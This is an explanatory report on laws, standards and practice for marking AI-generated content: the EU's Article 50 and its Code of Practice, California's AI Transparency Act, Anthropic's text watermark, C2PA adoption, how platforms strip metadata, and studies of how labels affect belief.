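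National authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

Article 50 doesn't prescribe a method. Companies that want more certainty can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June. According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission gave a favourable opinion on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so on 9 July.

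Signing the code is voluntary. By 18 November the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, 103 of them to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, Midjourney and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and show the authorities that their own methods are adequate. The Commission promises signatories "legal certainty", which somewhat overstates the benefit, because under the July amendments such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

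Signatories must mark images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs with at least two layers: digitally signed metadata that record whether the content is AI-made, and an imperceptible watermark. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), the news-industry standards body, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the criteria. Fingerprints and logs are optional and can't replace the two layers.

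Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, needs no mark. Detectors are less reliable just above this threshold than it implies. OpenAI's detector, for example, missed about a fifth of 200-token passages on psychology.

The Code is also lenient towards open models. It encourages but doesn't require developers to build the watermark into the model, and for open-source releases they only need to include a note in the documentation discouraging users from tampering with metadata. In April, WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on open models, privacy, the chain of provenance and public reporting. The final version does tell providers to keep private information out of the signed metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

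### How the Code defines robustness

The Code sets a stricter requirement for ordinary handling than for deliberate attack. Signatories must ensure that their marks withstand "typical processing operations", including compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning. For attacks such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content, they only have to ensure that someone assesses how well the marks hold up. Signatories choose which attacks are plausible enough to test.

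Neither requirement sets a minimum detection rate. Signatories measure their own error rates and may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Both requirements also apply only as far as is technically feasible. This limit matters most for text. The Code treats paraphrasing as ordinary handling, but Microsoft's researchers consider every text watermark vulnerable to it. A regulator could conclude that a watermark fails the Code if paraphrasing removes it, or that it passes because no better one exists. The second reading seems more likely, because the Code requires watermarks for plain text while describing them as less reliable.

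### Who gets to use the detectors

A signatory must provide a free detector for each kind of mark it uses, and must give the public access to it if the public may see the content. Each result must show whether it rests on metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can ask for a signed copy of the result with a hash of the content they submitted, and that copy could be useful evidence in a dispute. The service must delete submitted content as soon as it has checked it.

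Companies may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, until more reliable methods emerge. Companies must give these groups free access to all their detectors with no limit on requests, so a daily cap like the one on Google's public detector could not apply to them.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can route queries to the right detector through a common interface, run a shared service, or add a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use. This would make it easier for validators to check for many companies' watermarks. But a signpost also helps attackers, because attacks work better when the attacker knows which method made the watermark. The Code requires that the solution not weaken the other watermarks,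 but leaves companies to work out how.

Platforms have few duties here. The European Commission's Code only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata, and Article 50 doesn't require platforms to keep or display it.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, goes further on platforms, imposing duties at several stages between the generator and the viewer. Since 2 August 2026, providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users must offer a free public detection tool and let users add a visible label. They must also embed a hidden disclosure of the provider, the system and the time of creation in everything the system makes.

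From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check content for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, show users what it indicates about AI or camera origin, and not knowingly remove that data. From the same date, sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required disclosures. This rule addresses open models more directly than the EU's Code does. Cameras, phones and recorders first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must, by default, record the device and the time in a hidden disclosure. A feature like Apple's Reference mode, which photographers have to switch on, would probably not be enough by itself.

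The Act requires an AI provider's disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Young and colleagues at Microsoft object that this is not technically feasible. Screenshots easily remove credentials and attackers easily remove watermarks, which supports their objection.

However, the Act adds "to the extent it is technically feasible". If no permanent mark is feasible, companies presumably have to use the most durable one available, much as in the EU. The Act doesn't define "extraordinarily difficult", so a court might have to decide whether the phrase describes a mark that ordinary users can't remove but specialists can. The wording could also mislead the public into thinking that an unmarked picture can't have come from a large AI company.

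### China and India

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before Article 50. They require visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, and hidden labels in file metadata that identify the provider. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and sort the files into three groups. If the metadata show that AI made a file, the platform labels it as AI-generated. Without such metadata, the platform labels the file as possibly generated if the user declares AI use, or as suspected if the platform only finds traces of AI. Users can ask a provider for content without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The record makes misuse easier to trace, but could also expose someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

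India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover audio and visual content. Services that let people create synthetic content must label it prominently and add "permanent metadata" or another form of provenance as far as is technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to verify the answer.

| | EU | California | China | India |
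|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules apply from | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marking by older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Covers AI text | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden mark | Metadata and a watermark under the voluntary Code | Required, but no set method | Metadata; watermark optional | Metadata or another provenance method |
| Platforms must look for marks or signs of AI | No | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | Large ones must verify users' declarations |

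Chinese and Indian platforms must sometimes judge content that has no mark, using AI-based detectors or other indirect signs. This catches some material whose maker removed the mark, but platforms may also mislabel genuine recordings. California's platforms only have to report provenance data that the content already carries.

### Anthropic's watermark as a response to the law

Anthropic signed the EU's Code in July 2026 and explained on 14 August that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggests that the watermark may also serve to comply with California's law, but that law doesn't cover text.

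According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, as of early December the company had extended the watermark to many older models, but six of them may not always mark text reliably. Claude also attaches Content Credentials to supported image files, which anyone can check with a free tool. The text detector is still in private preview for the expert groups named in the Code and for some companies that need to check their own Claude output. A university can therefore apply for access, but a student it accuses of using AI apparently can't run the test independently.

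That imbalance matters because the detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported on 12 August that a mark might appear even if Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated a person's writing. Two days later, Anthropic explained that proofreading usually changes too few words to leave much of a mark. Translation is different because Claude chooses every word.

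This is why some people object that the watermark disadvantages those who write in a second language. Suppose one student writes an essay in English and has Claude correct the spelling, while another writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it. The detector will probably pass the first essay and flag the second, although both students did their own thinking.

Some disabled users face the same problem. A person who finds typing painful might dictate short notes and have Claude turn them into full sentences. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidelines exempt assistive communication tools that don't change the user's meaning, but not translations. Anthropic marks more than the law requires here, because Claude, a general-purpose model, watermarks all the text it generates. This person's text would therefore be marked despite the exemption, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes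 that users can't turn the mark off.

The watermark is accurate in both cases, since Claude did choose the words. The harm comes from a teacher or employer who treats the mark as proof of cheating. Letting people switch it off for translation or accessibility would spare these users, but anyone could then claim the exemption. It would be better for institutions to ask how someone used AI before punishing them, and to let the accused see and challenge the result.

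### Should marking be compulsory?

The best argument for a mandate is that it would lead more generators to mark their output. While many add no mark, people can infer little from a missing one. A company that marks its output alone gains little and may lose customers who dislike the marks, but a law that binds every company removes that disadvantage. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures, half of them AI-made, an unflagged picture had a 37.5% chance of being AI-made. If a mandate led to readable marks on 450 of the 500 AI-made pictures, that chance would fall to about 9%. A mandate can also give outsiders access to detectors that companies would prefer to keep private, as the EU's Code does for fact-checkers.

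The burden of watermarking seems modest, at least for large companies. Anthropic reports that its watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds no tokens. It also cites a Google DeepMind test on live Gemini traffic, in which users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers did not differ significantly.

Opponents can reply that the 50 pictures without marks are the ones that matter. People who want to deceive can choose an unmarked generator or remove the mark, while honest users leave it in place. The 9% figure is an average over all unmarked pictures, and the risk would be much higher for a shocking image of a politician just before an election. Compulsory marking could make the most harmful fakes look more credible. It also burdens small companies and people who use AI for legitimate help.

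This objection is a good reason not to treat unmarked content as genuine, but the case for marking pictures, sound and video still holds. Many people who spread fakes use whatever popular tool is at hand and don't remove the watermark, as happened with the false hospital picture of Mitch McConnell. The case for compulsory text watermarks is much weaker. Paraphrasing removes them, short passages can't carry them, and people who had Claude translate their own work are among those most likely to be flagged.

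## Who attaches provenance, who keeps it and who shows it?

A Content Credential or watermark helps a viewer only if a camera, editing program or AI generator attaches it, the services that handle the file keep it, and the last service displays its information. By late 2026, most large AI generators attached at least one of the two, but few cameras and hardly any news sites did. Social media platforms increasingly read them to label AI content, but usually delete the signed Content Credential afterwards.

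### Which generators mark their output

Adobe's Firefly has signed its pictures since March 2023, OpenAI's image generator since February 2024 and Google's Gemini since August 2025. In audio, the voice company ElevenLabs has signed its output since July 2024 and the music generator Suno since August 2026. At least 14 generators and AI editing services appear to have started signing between July and early December 2026, almost as many as in the previous three years. The EU's marking rules, which took effect in August, probably explain much of the increase.

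Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, checked what provenance information ten popular tools attached in September. Six of them (OpenAI, Gemini, Adobe, Grok, Runway and the video editor CapCut) attached Content Credentials, and OpenAI, Gemini and Runway also added Google's SynthID watermark. Meta AI added only ordinary metadata, Luma added only a visible mark, and Kling AI and HappyHorse added both. Kling and Meta's Muse began attaching Content Credentials in November.

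The same company may mark its output in one product and not in another. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) reported that OpenAI added Content Credentials and a visible logo to videos from its Sora app, but added neither to videos from Sora's version for software developers.

Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, leave a larger gap. Black Forest Labs signs pictures that customers generate through its Flux service, and fal, which hosts many companies' models, also signs its output. Both companies keep the signing key on their servers. A developer can't safely include the key in a download, because anyone could then sign any file in the developer's name. A picture generated at home therefore has no credential unless the user adds one. A watermark built into the model's weights would partly fill the gap, but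 the EU's Code only encourages developers to build one in.

### Cameras and editing programs

More than twenty products and services had passed C2PA's Conformance Program by early December 2026. They include six AI generators, among them OpenAI's, Google's and Runway's, and the camera apps on Google's and vivo's phones. No dedicated camera had passed, although Leica, Sony and Canon sell models that can sign photos. As of mid-2026, no desktop editing program had passed either, including Photoshop, Lightroom, Premiere and Capture One.

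These products can still sign files, but the signatures lead back to other lists. Leica's cameras and Adobe's editing programs use certificates from C2PA's old interim list, while Canon and Sony maintain their own lists. The standard began as a way for honest publishers to vouch for their work, but a validator that accepts only the official list would trust the record on a ChatGPT picture and not the one on a press photograph taken with a Leica and cropped in Photoshop.

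Sony gives camera owners C2PA certificates that can sign any file, so a valid certificate doesn't establish that a Sony camera took the picture. To confirm that, a newsroom also needs Sony's separate signature, which it can check only in Sony's cloud service.

The delay is partly due to the programme's full public launch coming only in October 2025. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne, a publicly trusted certificate authority issued the first production certificates under C2PA only in February 2026. Camera makers also have to get new certificates onto equipment they have already sold.

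### How many news pictures carry a credential

Very few images on news sites carry C2PA manifests. IPTC regularly downloads images from news sites around the world and checks them for manifests. In July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* recorded manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%). Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site.

OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. This list is more discouraging than the total because, apart from IPTC's own pictures, no image had a camera maker or news organisation as its latest signer. A camera's record might survive as an ingredient inside one of Adobe's records, but in three pictures at most.

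The crawl measures only what reaches readers, so it can miss signing done inside newsrooms, as when a photographer signs a picture and the website's software later removes the signature. One of the 15 manifests no longer matched its image, which IPTC says typically happens when a content delivery network, a service that stores and sends out copies of a site's files, recompresses the picture. Another had an expired certificate. IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers* also links to a story by the Canadian broadcaster CBC whose signed image no longer validates because the certificate is too old.

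### What platforms do with a marked file

Four tests between October 2025 and September 2026 uploaded AI-made files to social media and recorded what happened.

The Washington Post generated one video with Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it to eight platforms using their default settings. None of them kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open. One video can't establish how often any single platform keeps credentials, and the test didn't cover photographs. But if each platform had kept credentials half the time, independently of the others, all eight would have lost this one only once in 256 such tests, so losing the credential was clearly normal.

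Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool. The sample is large enough to show a general failure, but the average depends on which generators the testers chose, and either the generator or the platform can be responsible for a missing label.

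Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a file got a label depended partly on the device used to upload it, which suggests that a platform's phone app and website may process files differently. It also depended on the tool that generated the file. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, whereas Meta's website apparently attached no Content Credentials for platforms to find.

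For the September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked each of the ten tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, so the test produced 17 files. The researchers used new accounts to upload the files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight usable videos to YouTube. After 24 hours, they checked for an automatic label. The table's last column counts only files from the six tools that attached Content Credentials.

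| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, all uploads | Rijsbosch and colleagues, tools with Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TikTok | About 33% | 10 of 17 | 7 of 11 |
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 | 7 of 11 |
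| All | | 36 of 59 (61%) | 28 of 38 (74%) |

The study gives 61% as the rate for files with standard provenance signals, but seven of the 59 uploads were Luma files, which had only a visible mark. Without them the rate is 34 of 52, or 65%, which is still low for a test in which nobody had tried to hide anything. People who spread fakes may remove the marks first, so platforms probably do worse in everyday use.

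Instagram's labelling seems to have improved a great deal. In March it labelled 15 of 105 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and in September it labelled all five files from the same three companies. If its success rate were still one in seven and the uploads were independent, it would label all five about once in 17,000 tests. The uploads weren't fully independent, since the researchers made them all in a short period, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

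X labelled every file from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but none from Adobe or CapCut, although all six tools attached Content Credentials. TikTok labelled CapCut's files but none of the three from OpenAI and Runway. Both platforms may therefore recognise particular companies' marks instead of reading every valid record. The test used a single prompt and one or two files per tool, so it is too small to show whether this is so or to give a precise labelling rate for any platform, least of all YouTube.

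The researchers then downloaded their posts to see which marks had survived. Most of the original metadata and Content Credentials were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's detection tools could still recognise files. This is good evidence for requiring a watermark as well as signed metadata, as the EU Code does. TikTok also consistently attached a new record of its own label to downloaded files, and YouTube did so for some. Someone who receives a TikTok download can learn that TikTok considered it AI-made, but can no longer check the generator's signature.

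### Labels on posts already in circulation

Controlled uploads test whether a platform reacts to a mark when a file carries one. Researchers have to start from real posts to measure how often users see a label on the deepfakes they encounter.

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 by searching for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five connected with AI. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, and two or three of them judged each post. Among the 400 found through the risk-related words, they identified 43 deepfakes, as defined by the European Commission's guidelines. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. Deepfakes in the sample with visible view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

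With so few cases, the true rate for posts like these could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The sample also leaves out the best fakes, because the researchers counted a post only if they saw clear signs of manipulation. Five posts they had judged unclear or genuine had an AI label. The figure also can't show who was at fault, because the generator may never have marked the file, the person posting it may have removed the mark, or the platform may have ignored it.

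Some labels don't come from provenance signals. On Instagram and TikTok, users added about 40% of the labels in the full collection to their own posts. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, and the share of its posts with labels rose sharply for videos uploaded from July. The Washington Times (2026) reports that creators can remove a label they consider wrong, unless YouTube's own tools made the content or metadata show that it is fully AI-generated. YouTube thus treats this metadata as stronger evidence than its detector's results.

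A label may also be hard to find. Instagram showed 60% of its AI labels directly on the post, and YouTube 82%. The rest were in a description that users had to open.

### Why platforms strip metadata

When somebody uploads a photograph, a platform usually decodes it and makes several smaller copies for different screens. Many systems that predate C2PA write only the pixels to these copies. Leaving out the metadata saves storage and bandwidth. A 40-kilobyte manifest with thumbnails, for example, would make a 200-kilobyte picture a fifth larger. Removing metadata also protects people who don't realise that their photographs contain a home address or a camera's serial number.

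Copying the old manifest into the new files wouldn't work, because the hard binding would no longer match them. Like the newspaper in the earlier example, the platform would have to sign a new manifest for each copy, which would require managing signing keys and software for an enormous number of files.

The size and privacy arguments are weaker than they look. C2PA lets a file carry a small pointer to a manifest stored elsewhere, and a platform could redact location data while keeping the statement that AI made the picture. The cost of rebuilding old systems is a better excuse, but TikTok already attaches its own signed records to downloads, so it can evidently be done at scale. Brendan Quinn of IPTC told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they chose to prioritise it. He underestimates the engineering work, but he is probably right that platforms haven't made it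 a priority.

A platform can also read a credential, use it and still delete it. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Platforms choose separately whether to label a post and whether to preserve its record, and they have made much more progress on labelling.

### Why membership in C2PA doesn't change this

Google (which owns YouTube), Meta (Instagram and Facebook), Microsoft (LinkedIn) and OpenAI sit on C2PA's steering committee, and C2PA (2026) announced on 28 July that TikTok had joined them. These companies help run the standard, but their platforms have often failed to preserve the provenance data it defines.

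C2PA is voluntary, and membership doesn't oblige companies to preserve the credentials in other people's files. Its Conformance Program doesn't certify how a company handles those files either. Google can have a conforming camera app on its phones while YouTube discards the records that other cameras attach. C2PA could require steering committee members to preserve credentials, but that might drive out the companies whose cooperation it needs most. Law is a more likely remedy, and California's ban on knowingly removing provenance data takes effect on 1 January 2027.

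### Services that keep and display the record

Several companies that store and deliver files for websites have added support for keeping credentials. Cloudinary has offered it since July 2024, Cloudflare since February 2025 and Fastly since August 2025. Automattic added it in September 2026 to a service that speeds up image loading on WordPress sites. A publisher that uses one of these services can avoid the break in the provenance record that IPTC found. Zoom added Content Credentials to cloud recordings in October 2026.

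Platforms differ in how much they display. LinkedIn can show whether AI made all or part of an image, which app or device produced it, who issued the credential and when. X shows only "Made with AI". Most platforms don't disclose which certificates they accept, so outsiders can't tell how strictly they check a signature before acting on it.

YouTube, Meta and Google Search also have a "captured with a camera" label, but the four upload tests all used AI-made files, so none of them examined it. Nor did they measure how often a signed news photograph keeps its record or gets a label, which is what news organisations most need to know.

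### Suspilne signs its own photographs

Impersonation and recycled footage give news organisations reasons to sign what they publish. At a 2025 session on C2PA, the BBC showed how people had made fake BBC reports just by adding its logo and graphics to false information. Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology* records that the Tanzanian outlet Chanzo described similar impersonation and the recycling of old videos during crises. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, argues that the real task is now to sign what is genuine, although people once expected C2PA to expose fakes.

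Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, launched a test version of a content provenance system in July 2026. Readers of its website can click a small "cr" mark on a photograph to see where it came from and how it was edited. Suspilne cites wartime disinformation and realistic AI images as its main reasons, and wants to strengthen audience trust and protect its journalists' work. It started with photographs and plans to add audio and video.

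The system uses two kinds of certificate. One signs the data about a picture's origin and changes. The other identifies Suspilne as the publisher, under the Creator Assertions Working Group's extension. The certificate company SSL.com provided both for free. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras that support C2PA and for services to transfer and process the pictures securely. The British Foreign Office supported that funding, according to CEETV's *BBC* (2026). Suspilne's system has passed the Conformance Program ahead of every major camera maker.

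Two cameras can cover only a small part of a national broadcaster's work. On other photographs, Suspilne's signature can show that Suspilne published the picture, but not that a signing camera took it. The publisher's signature is more useful than the camera's to a reader worried about impersonation.

Some of the other claims made for the project go too far. One of its developers said that users shouldn't need to understand cryptography to know whether they can trust an image, because algorithms supervised by editors would do that work. But the algorithms can check only the provenance record, and editors still have to judge the image. BBC Media Action also argued that the system supports compliance with the AI Act's marking rules, but those rules apply to AI-generated content, not Suspilne's genuine photographs.

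Larger news organisations have gone further with video. The French public broadcaster France Télévisions began using C2PA every day in 2025. Rat (2025), who runs its technology laboratory, says in *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA* that it was the first broadcaster to do so systematically. Priestley (2026) reports in *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS* that the two companies have built a system meant to keep the provenance record intact through editing, packaging and distribution, fast enough for nearly live footage.

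Most broadcasters can't yet do this from end to end. Adobe Premiere supports C2PA, but 小寺 notes that specialist news-editing programs do not, and that a station's video servers and encoders would need to support it too. He advises newsrooms to require C2PA support when they buy equipment and to measure how many credentials survive their own production process.

Suspilne avoids many of these problems on its website because the same organisation signs the photograph, stores it and displays the record. It loses that control when a reader takes a screenshot or posts the picture on social media, where wartime fakes also circulate. The "cr" mark then helps only people who go to Suspilne's site to look for the original.

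## What do people conclude from a label, or from its absence?

An accurate label can still leave someone believing something false. "Made with AI" describes how a picture was made, but most people scrolling through a feed want to know whether the event in it happened. People have false assurance when they are more confident than a provenance signal, or its absence, justifies. Some viewers treat a valid credential as proof that the content is true. Others read too much into a missing label, and may decide that a picture is real because no platform has marked it as AI-made, or that it is fake because nobody has signed it.

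### A verified video with the wrong gunfire

In March 2024, the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, began attaching Content Credentials to pictures and videos it had checked. BBC News' *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify* said the feature confirmed where the material came from and "how its authenticity has been verified". In BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*, the developers say they aim to pass on to audiences the trust that BBC journalists have in what they publish.

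One of the videos showed an incident at a cemetery in Haiti, with gunfire on the soundtrack. BBC News added a correction on 28 March because a social media user had edited in some of the gunfire from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted that passage and changed its commentary.

The correction concerns only part of the sound and doesn't withdraw the footage, so the BBC had not certified a fake. But its journalists had checked the video and recorded their checks in a credential, and the sound was still misleading. A validator could not have detected the mistake, because somebody had added the gunfire before the BBC signed the file. Saved copies of the first version would presumably still pass validation. The credential did show viewers whose judgement they were relying on, and the BBC corrected that judgement in public.

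### What an AI label does to belief

Most experiments on AI labels have used text. Earlier studies had mostly relied on volunteers and had produced mixed results, so *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested one article on a random sample of UK adults. Half the participants saw a label saying the article was AI-generated. They rated it as less accurate than the other half did, but the label had little other effect.

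Images are more relevant to Content Credentials and watermarks. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to each of 1,354 people, about half from the US and half from the EU, and asked after each post whether they believed its claim. Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve had human-made ones, and in each set six claims were true and six were false. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. In a third group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made ones did.

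The researchers registered three predictions in advance: labels might make people think harder about every post, labels might make them think harder only about the labelled posts, or people might simply treat a label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true. The results mostly fit the third prediction. The table compares the group without labels with the other two groups combined. The changes are approximate, converted into percentage points from the published statistical model.

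| Image | Claim | Change in the share of people who believed the claim when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | About 3 points lower |
| AI-generated | True | About 5 points lower |
| Human-made | False | About 3 points higher |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

Only the first change is an improvement. The second means that people doubted accurate posts because of how they were illustrated. Better labelling made this loss larger: in the group that saw only correct labels, it was about 8 points.

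The experiment also measured how well people could distinguish true claims from false ones overall, using a standard statistic:

```
d′ = z(H) − z(F)
```

Here H is the share of true claims a person believed, F is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A person who is guessing scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone equally inclined to believe or disbelieve a claim, that is a drop from about 59% correct to 58%. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so the safest reading is that labels did not help people judge the claims.

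Half the claims with AI images in the study were true, so a label gave no information about whether a claim was true. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. On a real feed, realistic AI images of news events may well accompany false claims more often than true ones, in which case treating the label as a warning would work better than it did in the study. It would still fail for an old photograph with a false caption, which gets no AI label.

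A label that lowers belief in a post may not stop people from spreading it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research comparing labels about AI origin with warnings that a post may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels about AI origin alone did little to change whether people intended to engage with the posts. Warnings, or labels that combined both kinds of information, were better suited to discouraging the sharing of misinformation.

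### What people infer about unlabelled posts

The rise in belief in false claims accompanied by human-made images resembles the implied truth effect, a known side effect of fact-checking labels. When some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, as if somebody had checked and cleared them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers have explained the labelling policy to participants.

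The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. Altay and Gilardi, whose work Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, put AI labels on headlines and found no spillover to the unlabelled ones. People may respond differently to pictures. In an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles, Jakesch and colleagues found that attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only if participants thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI writing. Social media users now see such a mixture all the time.

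Labelling makes it reasonable to trust unlabelled images somewhat more, because it removes some AI-generated images from that group. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of images are AI-generated and half of those carry a readable signal. Suppose also that platforms label 61% of the images with a signal, the rate Rijsbosch and colleagues measured in their upload test, and never label a real image by mistake. About 23% of unlabelled images would then be AI-generated, compared with 30% of all images.

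Of 10,000 images, 3,000 are then AI-generated, 1,500 carry a signal and 915 get a label. That leaves 9,085 unlabelled images, of which 2,085 are AI-generated, or about 23%. In general:

```
P(AI-generated, given no label) = p(1 − sr) / (1 − psr)
```

Here p is the share of images that are AI-generated, s is the share of AI-generated images that carry a signal, and r is the share of signals that lead to a label. In the next table, p stays at 30% while s and r vary.

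| AI images that carry a signal | Signals that lead to a label | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 23% |
| 50% | 100% | 18% |
| 100% | 61% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 8% |

A viewer in the first case should lower their estimate from 30% to 23%. A viewer who lowers it to almost nothing is falsely assured. If half of the generators' output carried no signal, the estimate should fall only to 18%, even if platforms labeled everything that did carry one.

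Labels would also be less reliable if platforms mistakenly applied them to real images. If platforms mislabelled 1% of the 7,000 real images, 70 of the resulting 985 labels would be wrong, or about one in 14.

None of these percentages measures whether the claim beside a picture is true. The 77% of unlabelled images that are not AI-generated include staged scenes and photographs of events other than the one claimed.

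### Suspicion of unsigned content

Some supporters of C2PA want people to be suspicious of files that lack a credential. Alex Bores, as a member of the New York State Assembly, told Fortune that deepfakes were "a solvable problem" with C2PA. He compared an unsigned file to a banking website without a secure connection, saying "You would instantly be suspect." flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes* quotes these remarks and argues that the comparison fails.

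The comparison with banks fails for now. Nearly all banks use secure connections, so a bank site without one is unusual. In IPTC's July count, more than 99% of the images on news sites had no manifest, so a reader who followed Bores's advice would have to suspect nearly all of them.

The same problem is starting to reach the courts. In *C2PA and media authentication*, Brandon Epstein, a former police detective who works for the forensic software company Magnet Forensics, expects examiners will have to explain a missing manifest more often than they rely on one. His employer sells a competing kind of analysis, but his prediction is consistent with how easily files lose their credentials.

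### The liar's dividend

A person caught on a genuine recording can benefit from public fear of fakes by claiming the recording is fake. This benefit, known as the liar's dividend, grows as fakes improve because the denial becomes more plausible. The person doesn't have to prove the claim, since doubt may be enough to avoid consequences.

Several experiments that Höltervennhoff and colleagues review suggest that people are open to such denials. In two of them, warnings about deepfakes made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake videos. Hameleers and Marquart found that maliciously applied misinformation labels can make people believe authentic content less. Pfänder and Altay combined the results of 67 papers and found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. Participants in the labelling experiment showed the same tendency, with or without labels. This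 evidence is indirect because it concerns warnings and headlines, and a politician's denial may work differently.

Provenance could reduce the liar's dividend. The blogger vinchenkov imagines an investigative journalist who films a regulator making a secret deal with someone in the industry. If the video is unsigned, the regulator can call it AI-generated. If a camera signed it, the regulator has to claim something more specific, such as that the journalist filmed a screen or took control of the phone's software. Researchers have shown that a compromised phone can sign false pictures, so a liar could cite their work. But investigators can check a claim about a particular phone more easily than a general claim that anything can be faked.

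The same technology could enlarge the dividend for unsigned recordings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 recordings are fake and that none of the fakes has a valid credential. If only nine of the 900 genuine recordings are signed, an unsigned recording has about a 10% chance of being fake, the same as before checking for a signature. If 810 are signed, the unsigned group consists of 90 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, so the chance rises to 53%.

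Suspicion of unsigned recordings would then be reasonable on average, so a liar could use it to deny a genuine one. The 90 genuine recordings might come from old phones, from platforms that had removed the credential, or from people who left it out because a signature could expose them. Widespread signing would therefore protect a well-equipped newsroom but make it easier to dismiss a frightened witness. A liar could also support the denial with a reversal attack, which would make the genuine recording test as AI-generated.

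### Do people read the details?

C2PA responds to many of these problems by offering more information, which helps only people who open the full record. Probably few do. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that social media users typically spend only a few seconds on a post, and many of their participants had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them. In their own experiment, they printed the label on the image, so the results don't show how often people would open a record. Labels that platforms hide in a description probably affect belief less.

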